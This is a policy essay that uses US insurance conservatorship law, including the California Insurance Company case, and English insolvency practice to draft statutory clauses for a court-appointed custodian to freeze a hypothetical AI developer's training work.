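State law governs failing insurers in the United States, and many states base theirs on model acts from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators. The current model act treats conservation, rehabilitation and liquidation as three separate proceedings, according to the NAIC's *Receiver's Handbook for Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2023). Conservation gives the regulator time to decide what to do. Within 180 days, or up to 360 with the court's permission, the regulator must ask the court either to release the insurer or to order rehabilitation or liquidation. Many states have only the rehabilitation and liquidation proceedings.

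Before any of this, a court can issue a seizure order that keeps everything as it is while the regulator investigates. The court can issue the order without warning, and often in secret, so that the regulator can hand back a healthy insurer before customers hear about the problem and leave. An insurer that objects can get a hearing within 15 days of requesting one. Secrecy would probably not last long at an AI developer, where hundreds of employees would notice that their training runs had stopped.

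A milder measure, administrative supervision, leaves the managers in place, but they need the regulator's approval to sell assets, borrow, exceed a spending limit, replace senior managers or make unusual changes to the staff. Adding "start a training run" to that list would create a light version of a freeze.

The wording varies from state to state. Arkansas probably has the purest preservation mandate, in a provision on the local property of insurers based elsewhere. As PocketLaw's *Order of conservation or liquidation* reproduces it, the provision separates orders for the commissioner to take possession of the property and "conserve it" from orders to liquidate it.

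Texas limits the time more strictly than the model act. Under the Texas Insurance Code's *Duration of Conservatorship* (2005), a conservator has 90 days. The commissioner can extend this by 30 days at a time, up to 180 additional days, but only after finding in writing that the insurer will probably recover. A Texas conservatorship can therefore last at most 270 days, and the extensions are meant for rescuing the insurer rather than just preserving it.

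California gives its conservator, the insurance commissioner, more freedom. According to the California Department of Insurance, the commissioner may continue "as much, or as little" of the insurer's business as seems appropriate. A custodian freezing an AI developer would need similar discretion over which operations to continue.

### A solvent insurer that tried to leave California

California Insurance Company insures employers against injuries to their workers. In 2019 it had $1.1 billion in assets and, according to Insurance Business' *California appellate court affirms state regulator's authority to place insurers into conservation*, an A+ rating for financial strength. Its president was buying control of the company, and California's regulator had not approved the purchase by the seller's deadline. The company then arranged to merge into a new company in New Mexico, where the regulator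 agreed to a quick hearing.

Under California law, a court must appoint the commissioner as conservator if an insurer makes such a deal without the commissioner's written consent. The San Mateo County Superior Court did so on November 4, 2019, without notice to CIC. Its *Order Appointing Insurance Commissioner as Conservator and Restraining Orders* (2019) blocked the merger and suspended the directors' powers. CIC could not sell assets or issue or renew policies unless the conservator agreed, but it had to keep serving existing policyholders.

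The order also stopped CIC's business partners from cancelling their contracts because of the takeover. This protection had no fixed end date, whereas the one in the federal bank and housing statutes lasts 45 days.

CIC offered to accept an injunction against the merger instead, but the California Court of Appeal upheld the conservatorship in *Lara v. Cal. Ins. Co* (2025). The judges wrote that this appeared to be the first decision about a conserved insurer not in financial distress, but that the statute's wording did not require distress. They also thought the lower court could reasonably refuse to rely on an injunction, because CIC's managers had already tried to get around the regulator.

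Calder's situation would be fairly similar to CIC's. CIC was solvent, it lost control because of its conduct, and the court order distinguished between existing customers and new business. The difference is that nobody wanted to stop CIC from selling insurance altogether. The commissioner wanted to supervise how it left the state, and could draw up a plan for that.

| | Provisional liquidator | Insurance conservator | English administrator |
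|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A court, after a request to wind up the company | Usually a state court, at the regulator's request | A court, the company, its directors or certain lenders |
| What is forbidden | Usually, parting with assets without the court's permission | In CIC's case, new policies and asset sales without the conservator's consent | Lawsuits against the company without permission |
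| Who pays | The company | In CIC's case, the insurer, then a state fund | The company |
| How long it lasts | Until the court rules on the winding up | Up to 360 days in the model act and 270 in Texas; no fixed limit in CIC's order | One year, unless extended |
| How it ends | Winding up or release | Release, rehabilitation or liquidation | Rescue, sale or liquidation |

A US court can also tell an equity receiver to do nothing but hold property, though someone has to sue first.

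### Clauses for a freeze

Congress could assemble most of a freeze mandate from these laws. It would need roughly the following clauses:

1. Appointment. A court appoints the custodian at a regulator's request, after finding that simply ordering the company to stop would not be enough. The search for a milder measure comes from English practice. The court can act without notice if a warning would put the weights at risk, but it must hear the company within 15 days of a request, as under the model act's seizure orders.
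2. Purpose. The custodian must keep the specified AI work stopped. Second, it must preserve the models, hardware, records and key staff. It protects the company's solvency only as far as those two aims allow. The ranking comes from English administration and the duty to conserve from orders like Arkansas's. The first aim is new. The "best interests" clause in the 2008 housing statute would let a custodian favor the public, but would not require it.
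3. Forbidden acts. Neither the company nor the custodian may train a model, change its weights, transfer it or delete it without the court's permission. This combines the English ban on parting with assets and the California ban on new policies, and extends both to the custodian. After the Versilia case, the clause should add that a falling price is no reason to sell.
4. Permitted acts. The custodian may guard the premises, limit staff access, make secure backups, and pay for storage and salaries. NAIC's handbook recommends the first three for insurers, and the Versilia order allowed the provisional liquidators to pay staff. The court may also let the company serve existing customers with its finished models, as CIC had to do with its existing policies.
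5. Funding. A public fund pays what the company can't. In CIC's case, the conservator's costs came first from the insurer and then, if that money ran out, from California's Insurance Fund.
6. Findings. Every 90 days, the regulator must show the court in writing that resuming the work would still be dangerous. The written findings come from Texas and the 90 days from the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on suspending dangerous AI work.
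7. Exit. Within 360 days, the regulator must ask the court to release the company, let the work restart under conditions, or appoint a receiver. The deadline comes from the model insurance act. A receiver would still be subject to the ban on selling weights.

The ban on transfers and deletions needs exceptions. A custodian might have to move the weights to safer storage, or delete spare copies that a thief could find. The clause could allow both, as long as the custodian keeps at least two checked copies.

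The ban on changing weights would also limit repairs to a model that customers were still using. Engineers could block certain questions or go back to an earlier version without new training. If neither was enough, the custodian would have to switch the model off or ask the court to allow retraining.

Insurance law helps least with the funding clause. Utah lets the conservator of an outside insurer's local property sell some of it to cover costs, according to the Utah Code (2007). In a freeze, that could mean selling a model to pay for guarding it. CIC's conservatorship had cost well over $14 million by early 2026, according to Workers' Comp Executive's *Applied Underwriters' CIC Rehab Plan*. That covered the conservator's expenses, not the cost of running the insurer. Harwick, the larger invented developer, would run out of cash after about nine months of a full stop, before the 360 days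 ended. Congress would have to put enough money in the fund beforehand, or the custodian would soon be asking the court to let the company earn some.

Suppose a court appoints a custodian over Calder on March 1, and Calder asks for a hearing the same day. The hearing must take place by March 16. The regulator's first written findings are due on May 30 and the next on August 28. The regulator has to propose an exit by February 24 of the following year.

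### Would officials have too much discretion?

CIC's case shows how a conservatorship can grow beyond the problem that prompted it. The commissioner took over the company because of an unapproved merger, but the plan for ending the conservatorship also requires CIC to offer settlements to about 72 policyholders over side agreements that a commissioner had found unlawful, and requires another insurer to take over CIC's California policies. CIC called the conservatorship an "unprecedented use" of conservation to block a long-planned move, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

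The appeals judges accepted the plan. They reasoned that the regulator had held up the purchase because of the disputes over those agreements, so settling the disputes addressed the cause of the merger. California courts give the commissioner broad discretion. They ask whether an action reasonably relates to the public interest, and whether it is arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory.

A freeze could expand in the same way. An official might stop Calder's training run because of weak security and then refuse to release the company until it changed its pricing or its board. The draft mandate makes this harder because the regulator has to keep showing that the work itself would be dangerous. The custodian also can't restart or sell anything without a judge's permission.

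But someone still has to decide when the danger has passed. A judge could check that the regulator had evidence, but would probably defer to the regulator on what a half-trained model might be able to do. Congress could require the first order to list the conditions for release, such as passing a particular security inspection, so that officials would have to explain any they added later. This would work well for a security problem, but less well if officials feared abilities that nobody had yet learned to test for, because they couldn't say in advance what would reassure them.

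California law and the draft also place the burden of proof on different parties. A California conservatorship continues until a court finds that the reason for it is gone and that the insurer can properly run its own business again. Under that standard, Calder would need to convince a judge that an unfinished model was safe. Under the draft, the regulator would have to show every 90 days that the model was still dangerous. If the evidence was unclear, Calder would stay frozen under California's rule but not under the draft, so the burden of proof may matter more than the length of the freeze.

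### What would the owners be owed?

In England, a private applicant who asks a court to appoint a provisional liquidator usually has to promise to pay damages if the appointment turns out to be wrong. A government minister doesn't have to, so a company that the government wrongly shuts down may get no compensation. The CIC appeal concerned the commissioner's authority and plan, and offers little guidance on what the owners of a solvent company could claim.

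The draft's public fund would help pay Calder's bills, but it wouldn't replace lost customers or a lost lead over competitors. Shareholders would argue that the government had taken the value of their company for the public's benefit and should pay for it, even if the freeze was justified. The government could answer that the owners had no right to profit from dangerous work, and that it had taken nothing permanently. That answer would be less convincing after three years than after three months, and weaker if officials only suspected that the work was dangerous.

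A reasonable compromise might be for the government to promise, as a private applicant does, to pay damages if a court later finds that the freeze should never have begun. That would discourage weak cases, but unlimited damages could also discourage good ones. Congress could cap the damages at the company's direct costs and exclude lost profits, as it already does when a federal custodian cancels a contract. Suppose Calder had spent $180 million of its own money on six months of idle chips. It would recover that and the cost of restarting the training run, but nothing for customers who had left.

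### Can a deadline end the freeze?

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been in conservatorship for more than 18 years without a deadline, but CIC's case suggests that a deadline for proposing an exit isn't enough to prevent a long conservatorship. The commissioner filed a plan in October 2020, less than a year after the takeover, so he would probably have met the model act's 360-day limit. The trial court approved the plan in April 2024, and CIC's appeals took until November 2025. In early 2026 the conservator still expected to need nine to twelve months to find another insurer for the California policies.

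Much of this delay came from CIC's own lawsuits, and a frozen AI developer would presumably sue too. If the freeze's time limit were paused during appeals, Calder would lengthen its own freeze by defending itself, but if the limit kept running, Calder could drag out the case until the freeze expired. Congress could reduce the problem by giving courts a deadline for ruling, though judges might struggle to meet it in a technical case.

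More reports would not force a decision either. Utah requires the person rehabilitating an insurer to report to the court at least twice a year on the prospects for a plan and when it might be ready, according to FindLaw. A similar report on Calder would make delay more visible, but officials could file the same report for years.

One way to make the final date binding is to require the government to pay if it wants to keep the model frozen any longer. After two years, for example, the government would have to return Calder to its owners, and if officials still wanted the half-trained model locked away, they would have to buy the weights. Storing the weights would cost far less than keeping a company idle. Calder's engineers would still know how to train the model again, so the government would also need a separate order forbidding them from doing so.
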